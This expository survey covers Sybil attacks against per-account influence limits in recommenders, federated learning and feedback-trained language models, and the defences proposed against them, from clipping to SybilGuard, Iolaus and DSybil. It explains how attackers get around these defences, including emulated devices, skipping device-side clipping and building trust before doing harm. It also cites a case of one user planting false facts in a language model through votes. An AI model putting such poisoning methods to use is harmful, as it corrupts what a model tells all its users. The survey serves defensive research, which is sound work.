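# Sybil identities and per-account limits on learning from users

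## What per-account limits do and what they assume

A per-account limit caps how much any one account can change a machine learning model that learns from its users. The account is the identity to which the system applies the limit, such as a login on a film site, a subscription to a chatbot or, in some systems, a single phone. Much of the research on these limits comes from work on privacy, since a model that depends very little on one account reveals very little about that account's owner. The same limits also hinder poisoning, which means supplying false or chosen data to change what a model learns. This is the basis for bounded-influence arguments, in which a learning system is considered safe because no attacker can change it by more than a stated amount.

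The limits apply to accounts, but one attacker can control several. An account is a Sybil identity if it is one of several that a single person or organisation controls and presents as separate people. *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur's paper on peer-to-peer networks, gave the forging of multiple identities its name. How much a person gains from extra accounts depends on what each account contributes and how the system combines the contributions.

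### What one contribution is

A recommender system, such as the one behind a film site or an online shop, learns from ratings. It finds users or items with similar rating patterns and uses them to predict missing ratings. Each contribution is one account's rating of one item, and the rating scale already limits its size, for example to a maximum of five stars. An account gains influence by rating more items or by choosing them well.

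Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, describe the usual cycle of federated learning. A server sends the current model to some of the participating devices. Each device trains the model on its own data and returns the resulting change. The server then combines the changes by an aggregation rule, most simply an average, and the next round begins from the new model. One contribution is the update from one device, a list with one number for each parameter of the model. These numbers have no natural maximum, so a single malicious device can ruin a plain average by returning very large ones. Some systems also weight each update by the number of training examples behind it. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, point out that an attacker can inflate this weight by copying the examples.

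Language models learn from users less directly. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT by having the model write responses, scoring them with several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. An update in April 2025, which OpenAI soon withdrew, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also used people's choices between two side-by-side responses in tests that helped it decide whether to release a model. One contribution may therefore be a rating that affects training or a comparison that affects a release decision.

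It may also be something the user hardly thinks of as feedback. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes a code editor whose model suggests the programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of its scoring, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75 and a rejected one earns −0.25. The model handled over 400 million requests a day, and releasing a new version and collecting data on it took 1.5 to 2 hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports a similar loop for the same company's larger coding model, with a new version as often as every five hours. Neither Cursor's posts nor OpenAI's describe a cap on what one account can contribute, though one may exist.

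### Clipping and rate limits

Clipping scales down a contribution whose size exceeds a fixed maximum C. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, set out the version that federated learning uses, and *DP-LAC* (2026) still describes the resulting algorithm as the de facto standard for private federated learning. The first step is to measure the length of the update Δ, written ‖Δ‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. An update no longer than C passes unchanged. For a longer one, the system multiplies every entry by C/‖Δ‖, which brings the length down to exactly C. In one line:

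clipped Δ = Δ · min(1, C/‖Δ‖)

With C = 1, clipping shrinks an update of length 4 to length 1 and leaves an update of length 0.6 unchanged. Clipping never changes an update's direction, so an attacker's clipped update still moves the model in the direction the attacker chose, but by a smaller amount.

The choice of C is a compromise. McMahan and colleagues would ideally set it high enough that nearly all updates fall below it, since clipping distorts the average. But private training also adds random noise in proportion to C, and more noise slows learning. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models for Google's phone keyboard, Gboard. For British English, they set C at 5 based on the estimated median length of the devices' updates. A cap near the median still allows an attacker's update to be about as long as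 a typical honest one.

Who does the clipping also matters. In the procedure of Xu and colleagues, each device clips its own update, and some of their models also used secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. This is adequate for privacy, where the devices have no reason to cheat, but an attacker who rewrites the software on the device can skip the clipping. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) mentions a possible remedy, a cryptographic proof that a hidden value lies within a permitted range, if such proofs can be made efficient. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Gboard system in which devices instead upload encrypted training data, and the private training loop runs entirely on servers, inside hardware that isolates it from the operator. The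 bound below assumes a cap that the account holder cannot switch off.

A rate limit caps how many contributions from one account count in a given period. The system records each account's recent contributions and ignores or postpones any that exceed the limit. *Click Without Compromise* (2024), on measuring the effect of online advertisements, formalizes this by letting each user contribute at most a set number of conversions, such as purchases, per day. A related rule caps each user's total contributions, as in *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), which describes preparing a dataset so that no user accounts for more than a set number of the selected examples.

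Gboard has used a timer on each device that makes it wait before joining training again. Xu and colleagues report a 24-hour wait for one Spanish model, which they lengthened in steps of a day for others. Daly and colleagues compare two systems, the older of which used a 144-hour wait for an English model. Over 5,000 rounds of training, that timer kept each device to at most 8 rounds, at least 561 rounds apart. The newer system collects all the uploads before planning the schedule, which reduced the maximum to 3 rounds, at least 1,822 apart.

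Federated learning needs both clipping, which stops a device from sending one enormous update, and a rate limit, which stops it from sending a modest update in every round. Star and thumb ratings have a fixed scale that already limits the size of each rating, so the rate limit is the main constraint on an account's influence.

### The bound

Suppose that m accounts contribute to a mean and that the system clips each contribution to size C. The system adds the m contributions and divides by m, so one account's share of the result has length at most C/m. Now let k of the accounts act together. This number is the coalition size, whether one person owns all k accounts or many people cooperate. The length of a sum never exceeds the sum of the lengths, and the coalition's share is therefore at most

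kC/m

The coalition reaches this maximum when all its members send the same update at full length, which anyone who runs them all can easily arrange.

McMahan and colleagues prove the single-account case in a slightly more general form, where users have weights and are randomly selected each round. They divide by the expected total weight of the users in a round, which corresponds to m here. If the system instead divides by the total weight of the users who actually took part, a new account changes the denominator as well as the sum. Their bound for that case has an extra factor of two and requires a minimum value for the denominator.

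Suppose m = 10,000 accounts and C = 1. One account contributes at most 1/10,000 = 0.0001, and 500 of these accounts acting together contribute at most 500/10,000 = 0.05. (If the attacker instead added 500 new accounts to the existing 10,000, m would be 10,500 and the maximum would be about 0.048.) Ordinary users' contributions point in many directions and largely cancel out. If their combined contribution has a magnitude of 0.02 along the attacker's chosen direction, the 500 accounts can outweigh it with only 5% of the accounts.

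The ratio k/m behaves the same way in the larger populations of real systems. The British English model of Xu and colleagues had C = 5 and at least 6,500 devices in a round, so one device could supply at most about 0.0008 of an update. An attacker who wants to hold a twentieth of each round needs about a twentieth of the pool from which the rounds draw. For the Japanese model of Daly and colleagues, which had 17.8 million uploads that all took equal part, this means about 890,000 devices. The older system favoured devices that were available often or at unpopular hours, so a fake phone that always reported itself as charging and on Wi-Fi would presumably have counted for more than a real one.

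The bound applies to a single mean. Over a whole training run the shares accumulate, and honest devices start each round from a model the coalition has already moved, so their later updates differ too. The bound also doesn't directly limit changes in behaviour, since a small change in the parameters may completely change a particular answer. This gap between the bound and behaviour is widest for language models, where a vote acts through a reward. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single ordinary user, using only prompts and votes, could plant false facts in a model for all its users.

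Privacy guarantees depend on the number of accounts in a similar way. Under differential privacy, adding or removing one user's data changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance for failure. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) cites the standard result that when a guarantee protects single records, ε becomes kε for a user with k records. The same reasoning applies when a guarantee protects single accounts and one person holds k of them. With ε = 1, ten accounts raise the permitted factor from about 2.7 to about 22,000.

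### The account and the person

The limits described so far apply to accounts, not people. A cap of 0.0001 on each account's contribution is a cap of 0.0001 on each person's only if each person holds one account, which authors often assume without comment. The pseudocode of Xu and colleagues counts "users" in each round, although the timer, the local data and the update all belong to a device. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) states a robustness bound for language model post-training in terms of the number of user preferences an attacker controls, which is even further from counting people. Douceur states explicitly that a system must ensure that distinct identities belong to distinct entities. A bounded-influence argument also requires the people behind the accounts to decide independently.

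An attacker can break this assumption by making accounts in bulk. Mozaffari and colleagues note that an attacker can run many copies of a phone emulator on one machine and enter each copy into federated learning as a separate device. This costs little and gives the attacker full control of every copy. They consider this attack unrealistic against Gboard or Apple's Siri, which have defences against fake devices, but realistic against applications built on third-party code.

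An attacker can instead buy or steal accounts that already exist. Real people opened some of these, so a check at registration would have found nothing wrong. For official certificates of identity, *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* therefore requires the issuer to discover and revoke lost and stolen certificates as well as to give each person only one. Taking over real devices is harder than inventing fake ones. Mozaffari and colleagues found that studies of compromised devices usually assume the attacker holds less than 1% of the total, while studies of fake devices assume more than 10%. An attacker can also combine the two methods by using data from a few stolen devices to make many fake ones more convincing.

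A company might pay 500 real people to rate its products, or to vote down a chatbot's answers about a rival. Each account would belong to a different person, so proof of personhood, a credential which shows that its holder is a distinct human being, would not expose them, even though they are not acting independently.

People may also coordinate without being paid or pretending to be someone else. For example, admirers of a film may agree to give it five stars, or members of a forum may decide to vote down a certain kind of answer. It is debatable whether this is manipulation, since a system that learns from its users ought to respond when many of them want the same thing.

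Strictly speaking, only making accounts in bulk is a Sybil attack, because the other methods don't involve forging identities. In practice the term is used more loosely, and Fung and colleagues let their attacker either create accounts or take over honest ones. The bound doesn't depend on where the accounts come from, so five hundred emulated phones, stolen logins, hired raters or enthusiastic fans all give k = 500 and a maximum of 0.05. The source does affect the choice of defence and the price of each account.

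Clipping gives some protection against all of them. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* reports that clipping considerably limited the attacks known at the time, and that an attacker needed many devices for reasonable success. An attacker who can't send larger updates therefore needs more accounts. *MPAF* (2022) describes an attack that adds fake devices, and reports that it stayed effective under clipping.

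Rate limits fail in the same way, because each new account gets its own allowance. Under Gboard's 144-hour timer, a person with one device would need more than eight years to make 500 contributions, while a person with 500 devices needs only one turn on each. Getting a new allowance may not even require a full new account. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) describes the usual rule in federated learning, where each device stores its own record of the round it last took part in and waits until enough rounds have passed. A newly created copy has no such record, so it is eligible at once unless the server checks it some other way. An operator can make new accounts wait before their contributions count, but someone with 500 accounts can wait out all the delays at the same time.

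## Proofs about telling one person from many accounts

A per-account limit would also limit each person if the system could tell which accounts belong to the same person. Douceur proved in 2002 that participants in a network who know each other only through messages can't tell this, except under conditions he considered unrealistic for any large system. Later researchers accepted that some Sybil identities would get in, and used friendships, which are harder to fake than accounts, to limit the number or influence of those identities.

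### Douceur's four results

Douceur distinguishes entities, such as people, companies or computers, from the identities they present. An identity corresponds to an account and may be as simple as a cryptographic key. Correct entities follow the rules and each present one identity, while faulty entities may present several. All entities communicate over a shared channel and can't observe one another directly. Douceur made this setting easy to defend by assuming that every message arrives and that nobody can block the channel or break the encryption, so an attack that succeeds here should also succeed on a real network.

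Without a trusted agency, the members of such a network can test a newcomer themselves or rely on already accepted members to vouch for it. A test can show that two identities belong to different entities only if it demands something that one entity could not do for both. One of Douceur's examples is a puzzle that takes many guesses to solve but a single calculation to check.

Suppose that an attacker has ρ times the resources of the weakest computer that the system has to admit. The attacker can then present

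g = ⌊ρ⌋

identities, where the brackets mean rounding down. This follows because g of the weakest computers could pass g tests, and the attacker has at least as many resources as all of them together. A server with 1,000 times the computing power of an old phone can therefore pass for 1,000 old phones. Harder puzzles don't help, since they would shut out the phones before they troubled the server.

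Even this limit holds only if the system tests everyone at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker can use the same computer to pass the test for one identity after another, without limit. Storage is a partial exception, because a system can give each identity a large block of random data to keep and ask for pieces of it for as long as the identity exists. But the block has to fill most of an honest member's disk to be effective.

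If a system accepts any newcomer that q accepted identities vouch for, an attacker who controls q accepted identities can add any number of new ones. Douceur shows that a set F of faulty entities can obtain those q identities if it has at least q members, or if its combined resources equal those of q + |F| of the weakest computers. For example, if q = 100 and the weakest computers are old phones, a single attacker with the power of 101 old phones can do this.

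An attacker with only one old phone can also multiply if the correct entities, a set C, carry out their tests at different times. The attacker divides them into groups of q and presents a different identity to each group, one group after another. Each identity collects q vouchers, which gives the attacker

g = ⌊|C|/q⌋

identities. With 10,000 correct entities and q = 100, the phone becomes 100 identities. To prevent this, all the testers have to act at once, and honest members must be able to answer them all at once. Douceur shows how to do this for puzzles, by combining them into one whose solution satisfies every tester. He doubts that it is possible for storage, because data kept for one tester takes up room that another needs.

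These results mean that a system can withstand fewer attackers. If it tolerates a fraction φ of faulty identities and each faulty entity can present g of them, it tolerates only φ/g of faulty entities. With φ = 20% and g = 10, the limit is 2%, or 20 attackers among 1,000 entities, with 200 identities between them. The exact limit is slightly higher, at 24 attackers with 240 of 1,216 identities, because the extra identities also raise the total. The same division applies to a per-account limit. A model that can withstand 500 colluding accounts can withstand only 50 colluding people if each can open ten.

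### Whether this applies to a company's platform

Douceur's results are about systems without a central authority, and a company that runs a rating site or a chatbot is a central authority. It creates every account, sees all the activity and can close any account. It doesn't need its users to vouch for one another, so it can avoid the attacks on vouching.

But a company can control its accounts without knowing who is behind them. If it relies on tests at registration, it is in much the same position as Douceur's network, because people register at different times and an attacker can pass the tests one after another. In *Iolaus*, Molavi Kakhki, Kliman-Silver and Mislove (2013) note that accounts on rating sites were typically free and required only an email address and a solved CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. In *SybilGuard*, Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues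 (2008) point out that an attacker can repost such puzzles on another website and have its visitors solve them.

To do better, the platform has to rely on the records of an institution that deals with people more directly, such as a telephone company or a state. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* treats a central authority as the only existing solution. Here that authority is the telephone company or the state, and the platform's guarantee is only as good as that institution's records. A telephone company, for example, records subscriptions, and one person may have several.

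Douceur warned about this kind of reliance, using the example of CFS, a storage system that identified computers partly by their internet addresses. CFS therefore depended on ICANN, which oversees the allocation of those addresses but had no part in the system. A proposed privacy feature for the next version of the internet protocol would have removed much of the central allocation that CFS assumed, even though nobody intended to weaken CFS. Similarly, a telephone company that cuts the price of its numbers may weaken every platform that uses a number as evidence of a person.

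Borrowed records have other drawbacks. Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues observe that asking for sensitive information or payment may scare away many potential users, and that it may be hard to find one institution that users worldwide will trust. They looked for a defence that avoids both problems.

### Friendships as a limit on Sybil identities

SybilGuard, a system by Yu and colleagues, starts from a graph in which each point is an identity and each link is a friendship. An attacker can create any number of identities and link them to one another, but must win a real person's trust to create a link to that person, called an attack edge. If the attacker has many identities and few attack edges, the graph has an unusual shape, with only a few links connecting a large region to everyone else.

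SybilGuard tests for this shape without a map of the whole graph. Each person randomly pairs incoming links with outgoing ones and keeps the pairing fixed, so a route arriving over a given link always leaves by the same outgoing link. Everyone sends a route of w steps along each of their links. A person accepts a stranger if enough of their own routes, normally half or more, cross one of the stranger's.

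Two honest people's routes will very probably cross if w is large enough. A Sybil identity's route can reach the honest region only over an attack edge, and this is where the fixed pairings matter. Because each pairing is one-to-one, anyone can trace a route backwards from any link, and only one route can pass over that link as its first step, only one as its second, and so on up to w. An attack edge therefore has room for at most w Sybil identities. With a attack edges, an honest person accepts, with high probability, at most

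a · w

of them, however many the attacker has created.

This bound is weak because w is large and has to grow roughly as √n · log n, where n is the number of honest people. In a simulated network of a million people with 24 friends each on average, Yu and colleagues found that w needed to be 1,906. They then gave about 100 attackers a total of 2,500 attack edges. The method still worked as designed for 99.8% of honest users, whose routes mostly stayed among honest people. But the bound was too loose to be useful, since it allowed 2,500 × 1,906, or about 4.8 million, Sybil identities, nearly five times the honest population. Even about 525 attack edges, which 21 people with 25 friends each could supply, are enough for the bound to permit as many Sybil identities as honest ones.

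In *SybilLimit*, Yu, Gibbons and colleagues improved on SybilGuard with a protocol that accepts on the order of log n Sybil identities per attack edge. The difference grows with the network. Going from one million users to 100 million multiplies SybilGuard's allowance per attack edge by about 13 and SybilLimit's by about 1.3.

For a system that learns from its users, this kind of result would limit the number of accounts an attacker can use to a multiple of the number of friends the attacker can make, no matter how many accounts the attacker opens. The limit is less effective against stolen accounts, which already have friends. Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues suggest that honest users limit themselves to about 30 links, so that each stolen account adds only a few attack edges. They also note that hijacking many computers helps an attacker only to the extent that the computers' owners already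 belong to the system.

### Votes and ratings

Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues, in *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses*, distinguish methods that detect Sybil identities from methods that tolerate them. A rating site can tolerate Sybil identities, since it doesn't need to know which accounts are fake if the fake ones together have little effect on its ratings.

*Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) presents SumUp, a system that limits bogus votes. SumUp sends votes through the graph of friendships towards one user, the collector, and restricts how many can pass over each link. With high probability, the number of bogus votes that arrive is no greater than the number of attack edges, so someone with 20 attack edges gets at most 20 bogus votes through, whether they have 20 accounts or 20,000. The method suits a company's platform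 because it assumes a central party that holds all the votes and the whole graph.

Molavi Kakhki and colleagues found three weaknesses in SumUp. It assumes that no attackers are close to the collector, and an attacker who is close can cast several votes per attack edge. An attacker can also spread attack edges over several accounts and cast a vote from each, while an honest user with as many friends has only one vote. Finally, SumUp has no defence against votes that an attacker buys from real users.

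Molavi Kakhki and colleagues show why it is impractical to require that an attacker gain nothing by splitting one account into several. If a rater has two friends who are each linked to the collector, the rater may be a real person, or either friend may have invented the rater to gain a second rating. A rule that never rewards inventing raters must therefore give this rater a weight of zero. The same argument applies to anyone who can reach the collector by more than one separate path, which includes nearly everyone on a real network.

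Their own system, Iolaus, only caps the total weight of an attacker's accounts. It treats each friendship as a link that can carry one unit of weight, calculates how much weight each rater could send to the collector, and divides a link's capacity among raters when too many need it. An attacker's accounts can't send more weight than the attack edges can carry, so a person with three attack edges has a total weight of at most three.

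In one of their examples, the collector has three friends: A, B and C. D is a friend of B and C, and E is a friend of D. Everyone except C has rated a restaurant. A gets a weight of 1 because nobody else needs its pipe to the collector. D can send one unit through C, but has to share B's pipe with B and E. Iolaus first divides the pipe from D to B equally between D and E, then divides B's pipe to the collector. B ends up with 0.5, D with 1.25 and E with 0.25. If D had invented E, the two accounts would together have a weight of 1.5, the same as D would have had alone.

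Hired raters are harder to handle because a real person with ordinary friendships has an ordinary weight. Iolaus therefore replaces each rating with its rank among all the ratings from the same account. If an account has n ratings, the one in position i from the bottom scores (i − 0.5)/n, and tied ratings share their average. For example, if an account gives five stars to one business and two stars to each of two others, the scores are 0.83, 0.33 and 0.33. If an account's only rating is five stars, it scores 0.5, the same as a lone one-star rating would. In the Yelp data that Molavi Kakhki and colleagues collected, accounts had fewer than two ratings on average, so most bought ratings would be worth little. An attacker who owns the account can raise the score by giving low ratings to many other businesses, but this takes more work.

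Molavi Kakhki and colleagues tested both ideas on Yelp data from Boston and San Francisco by simulating up to 200 attack edges or 200 bought ratings in favour of a poorly rated business. The business rose much less under Iolaus than under SumUp in both cases. Bought ratings moved it further than Sybil identities did. The protection slightly reduced accuracy. For Boston, Iolaus's ordering of two businesses matched the order implied by a user's own ratings 70.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for Yelp's ratings.

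Both systems calculate a result for one collector at a time. This suits a recommender, which already makes separate predictions for each user. A shared language model has no obvious collector, so its operator would have to choose some trusted accounts to act as collectors. The operator would also need a graph of friendships, which people don't create just by using a chatbot. Molavi Kakhki and colleagues note that some services let users import their friends from other networks.

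### Field tests on Renren and Tuenti

The bounds above all depend on the number of attack edges, so they are useful only if attackers make few friends among real people. Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011), in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, checked this on Renren, then the largest social network in China, with 120 million users. They had the records of 667,723 accounts that Renren had identified as fake, mostly for sending spam.

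About 80% of these accounts had no link to another fake account (the paper's introduction gives the figure as more than 70%). The rest had formed links mostly by accident. If attackers had linked their accounts on purpose to make them look genuine, they would probably have done so before approaching real users, but the links appeared at random points in each account's history. Yang and colleagues looked at the attackers' software, which searched for popular users and sent them friend requests. Successful fake accounts became popular themselves, so the software sometimes sent them requests too.

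In a sample of 1,000 fake and 1,000 genuine accounts, the fake ones had 26% of their friend requests accepted and the genuine ones 79%. But the fake accounts sent requests so often that they still gained many friends. The largest connected group contained 63,541 fake accounts, with 134,941 links among themselves and 9,848,881 links to real users (attack edges), or about 155 attack edges per account. With that many, SumUp's bound would allow every one of these accounts to vote.

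SybilGuard was arguably designed for closer ties than friendship on Renren. It was meant to use links only between people such as relatives and colleagues, who would exchange a secret key by telephone or in some similar way. However, Yang and colleagues cite measurements which suggest that in networks of such close ties, random routes don't reach all parts of the honest region quickly. SybilGuard needs them to, and honest users may otherwise fail to recognise one another.

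The results from Tuenti, the largest social network in Spain, were more encouraging. In *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues describe SybilRank, which starts by giving trust to some accounts that the company has checked by hand. Each account then repeatedly divides its trust equally among its friends. SybilRank stops after about log n rounds, before much of the trust has crossed the attack edges, and ranks accounts by their trust divided by their number of friends. If attack edges are placed at random and trust spreads quickly among honest users, the number of Sybil identities that rank above honest users is at most on the order of log n per attack edge.

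Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on Tuenti's 11 million accounts and had staff inspect samples from the bottom of the ranking. Nearly all of the lowest 50,000 accounts were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. Only about 5% of the accounts that users reported as abusive were fake. Cao and colleagues estimate that staff could find 180,000 fake accounts in 570 hours with SybilRank, or in about 10,300 hours with user reports.

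Above the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts, the proportion of fakes fell abruptly to about 50% and then to 10%. Cao and colleagues attribute this to fake accounts that had befriended many real users, as some had on Renren. Tuenti kept the total number of fake accounts confidential, so it is unclear what share SybilRank missed. Tuenti also suited the test because new members could join only by invitation, so every fake account started with at least one link, often to another fake account, while an account on Renren could start with none.

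Later systems made more use of how real people respond to fake accounts. Boshmaf (2016) reports that Íntegro, which first predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes, was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank at Tuenti. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, which detected new fake accounts in Facebook data after only a few friend requests, partly from how the recipients responded. Given a fake account and a genuine one, it gives the fake the higher score more than 90% of the time. Such detection helps reduce the number of Sybil identities, but it doesn't put a limit on how many remain, which a bounded-influence argument needs.

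## Proofs about influence that accounts must earn

A fixed cap gives an account opened this morning the same influence as one that has rated films honestly for ten years, so an attacker who opens more accounts gains influence at once. A system can instead give new accounts almost no influence and increase it as their contributions prove right. The attacker can still open 5,000 accounts, but has to make each of them useful before it can do much harm. Honest newcomers also have to earn their influence this way.

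### What distrust costs newcomers

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies this cost in a simple game. In each period the system pairs the players at random, and each player either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get nothing. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. After each period some players leave and new ones replace them. Everyone can look up an identity's past actions, but not who is behind it.

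If nobody can change identity, everyone can cooperate all the time, because other players will defect against a defector in the next period. If new identities are free, a player can defect in every period, return under a new name each time, and get a payoff of 2 per period instead of 1.

One remedy is for established players to defect against newcomers, who cooperate anyway. A player who cheats still gains 1 in that round, but returns in the next round as a newcomer and gets −1 instead of 1 from the next established player. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying one's dues". Honest newcomers are treated the same way, since nobody can tell them from returning cheats. Each meeting between a newcomer and an established player produces a total of 1 instead of 2.

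In theory, other rules could be easier on newcomers. For example, everyone could trust newcomers until the first defection and then stop cooperating for good, but one malicious player or one wrong keypress would end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that if a small, constant share of actions are malicious or mistaken, no stable set of strategies in a large population achieves much more cooperation than paying dues.

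Friedman and Resnick also describe an online support group of about 400 members in which a girl posed as the parent of a premature baby. The group then began to verify that its members were really parents of premature babies, and the suspicion put some newcomers off. An entry fee would let a group trust newcomers, but would exclude people who can't afford it or have little to gain. They prefer a certificate that gives each person one anonymous identity per forum, an early form of proof of personhood.

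### The Influence Limiter

Resnick later worked with Sami on the Influence Limiter, a recommender in which accounts must earn influence by rating accurately. They presented it in *The influence limiter* (2007) and summarised the results in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008). The idea comes from prediction markets, where a trader gains or loses depending on whether the trade moved the price closer to the truth.

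The Influence Limiter works for one target user at a time, or for a group who all receive the same recommendations. It has four steps:

1. When an account rates an item, the system records how much the rating changes its prediction of what the target will think of that item.
2. When the target rates the item, the system calculates whether that change made the prediction more or less accurate, and by how much.
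3. It adds up the account's help and subtracts its harm.
4. Before the account's next rating takes effect, the system shrinks the rating's influence until the worst harm it could do is no greater than this total plus a small starting allowance, c/n.

Resnick and Sami call a recommender (n, c)-robust if an attacker with at most n fake identities can't cause more than c of immediate damage, summed over all items. The operator chooses n and c in advance. An account can't do more than c/n of net harm, however long it exists.

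Suppose that n = 1,000 and c = 1, so each account starts with an allowance of 0.001. Predictions run from 0 (the target will dislike the item) to 1 (the target will like it), and the error is the squared difference between the prediction and the target's own rating. A new account tries to raise a prediction from 0.5 to 0.9. If the target disliked the item, the error would rise from 0.25 to 0.81. This harm of 0.56 is far more than the allowance, so the system lets the prediction rise only to about 0.501. If the target likes the item, the error falls by almost 0.001 and the allowance roughly doubles.

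The table continues the example, with the account trying to make the same change each time and the target always liking the item.

| Rating | Allowance before | Prediction moves from 0.5 to | Allowance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.001 | 0.501 | 0.002 |
| 2nd | 0.002 | 0.502 | 0.004 |
| 5th | 0.016 | 0.516 | 0.031 |
| 8th | 0.114 | 0.603 | 0.207 |
| 10th | 0.352 | 0.776 | 0.551 |
| 11th | 0.551 | 0.895 | 0.790 |

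The account has almost full influence by its eleventh rating. An attacker who owns it can then do 0.551 of harm by promoting an item that the target dislikes. But the account's earlier ratings have already done 0.550 of good, so the net harm is still 0.001.

With 1,000 such accounts, the attacker can cause at most 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 of net damage, and with 5,000, at most 5. The bound grows in proportion to the number of accounts, as it does under clipping, but it covers the whole life of the accounts, whereas a clipped account gets a new share every round.

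The bound applies to net damage and doesn't protect any particular item. An attacker who wants to promote one book can earn influence on hundreds of unrelated items, then use it all on that book. Resnick and Sami accept this deliberately, because a strict limit on each item would also stop accurate raters from gaining influence. The allowance also applies separately to each target, so the same 1,000 accounts could do up to 1 unit of damage to every user of the site.

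### The cost in honest information

An honest newcomer's first ratings count for almost nothing, so the system loses the information in them. Resnick and Sami prove that the total loss for each honest rater is at most on the order of

log(n/c)

The logarithm arises because, as in the example, an account's allowance starts at c/n and roughly doubles with each good rating. Reaching full influence therefore takes about log₂(n/c) good ratings, which is about 10 for n = 1,000 and c = 1, about 12 for n = 5,000, and about 20 for n = 1,000,000. An operator who fears 5,000 fake accounts instead of 1,000 can bring the maximum damage back down to 1 by requiring two or three more ratings from each honest user.

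This burden is small for people who rate hundreds of films but large on a site like Yelp, where most of the accounts that Molavi Kakhki and colleagues collected had too few ratings to get beyond the second row of the table.

In *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems* (2008), Resnick and Sami prove that any (n, c)-robust recommender, whatever its design, must in the worst case discard information on the order of log(n/c) from each honest rater. Their proof uses attackers who rate at random. If 1,000 accounts guess by tossing a coin, about one of them will be right ten times in a row, so after ten correct ratings the system can't tell an informed person from a lucky fake. With a million accounts, about one will be right 20 times in a row. The system has to limit the influence of lucky guessers, and doing so also limits honest people with the same record.

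No useful recommender can therefore be robust against an unlimited number of Sybil identities. As the number of identities, n, grows, the record an account needs before the system can trust it grows without limit, and the system eventually discards everything honest raters contribute. A proof that limits influence by making accounts earn it still needs an assumption about how many accounts the attacker has.

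### Damage that the bound leaves out

The Influence Limiter counts only a rating's immediate effect on a prediction. But a rating also affects later predictions, because the recommender uses it to learn which users and items are similar. An attacker may give ratings that are harmless or even helpful now but make the system misinterpret later honest ratings. Resnick and Sami consider this a greater danger for recommenders than for markets, since recommenders often use well-known algorithms whose behaviour an attacker can predict. Ignoring later effects is also a serious gap for any model trained on user feedback, where a contribution may do nothing until the next version of the model.

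*DSybil* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2009) raises a related objection to rewarding raters according to the order in which they vote. If an attacker knows that an item will be popular, fake accounts can praise it first. They receive credit for improving the prediction, although honest users would soon have improved it just as much. The attacker can then use this credit to do harm. The Influence Limiter's bound still holds, but only because it counts the early praise as help. The damage could exceed c when compared with what would have happened without the attacker.

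### DSybil

Yu, Shi and colleagues instead propose DSybil, which is meant to withstand an unlimited number of Sybil identities over time. Several of them had designed SybilGuard, which relies on friendships between users, but they argue that friendships can't protect a recommender well enough. Perhaps only 1% or 0.1% of honest users vote on any one item, so an attacker who compromises a small share of all accounts can outvote the honest voters.

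DSybil makes recommendations to one user, whom Yu, Shi and colleagues call Alice. Each item is either good or bad in her opinion, and a vote always means that the voter considers the item good. Every account starts with no trust. If the combined trust of an item's voters reaches a threshold, set here at 1, the item is "overwhelming". DSybil recommends any overwhelming item if there is one, and otherwise picks an item at random. What happens next depends on Alice's verdict:

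- If the item is bad, DSybil halves the trust of everyone who voted for it.
- If the item is good but wasn't overwhelming, the voters who had no trust share a total of 0.5 between them, and DSybil then doubles the trust of all the item's voters.
- If the item is good and was overwhelming, nobody's trust changes.

The fixed total of 0.5 is the main protection against new accounts. In the Influence Limiter each new account brings its own allowance, but here an attacker who adds accounts only divides the same 0.5 into smaller shares. A trial period wouldn't achieve this, because if accounts had to vote for ten good items before gaining influence, Sybil identities could do that and then start to cheat.

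DSybil also needs the rule that nobody gains trust from an overwhelming item. Alice would have received a good recommendation without the extra votes. If DSybil rewarded every correct vote, an attacker could have all the Sybil identities vote for good items until each had enough trust to make a bad item overwhelming by itself. The number of bad recommendations would then grow in proportion to the number of Sybil identities. The rule does let an attacker keep honest voters from gaining trust, by voting for the same good items and making them overwhelming, but Alice gets good recommendations while this goes on.

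The proof compares the trust an attacker can gain with the trust lost on bad recommendations. When an overwhelming item is bad, its voters lose at least 0.5 of trust. The attacker can gain at most 1.5 each time Alice tries a good item that wasn't overwhelming, so each such item gives the attacker enough trust for at most three bad recommendations. The number of these items is also limited, because they increase the trust of honest voters who share Alice's taste, whom Yu, Shi and colleagues call guides. Once a guide has enough trust, everything the guide votes for is overwhelming.

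Let D be the smallest number of guides who between them have voted for a fraction f of the good items, and let p be the minimum fraction of good items in each pool from which DSybil chooses. At most M Sybil identities and W honest users vote on any one item. The expected number of bad items that Alice tries is then at most

(1 + 2p)/(p · f) · D · ⌈log₂(4(W + M))⌉

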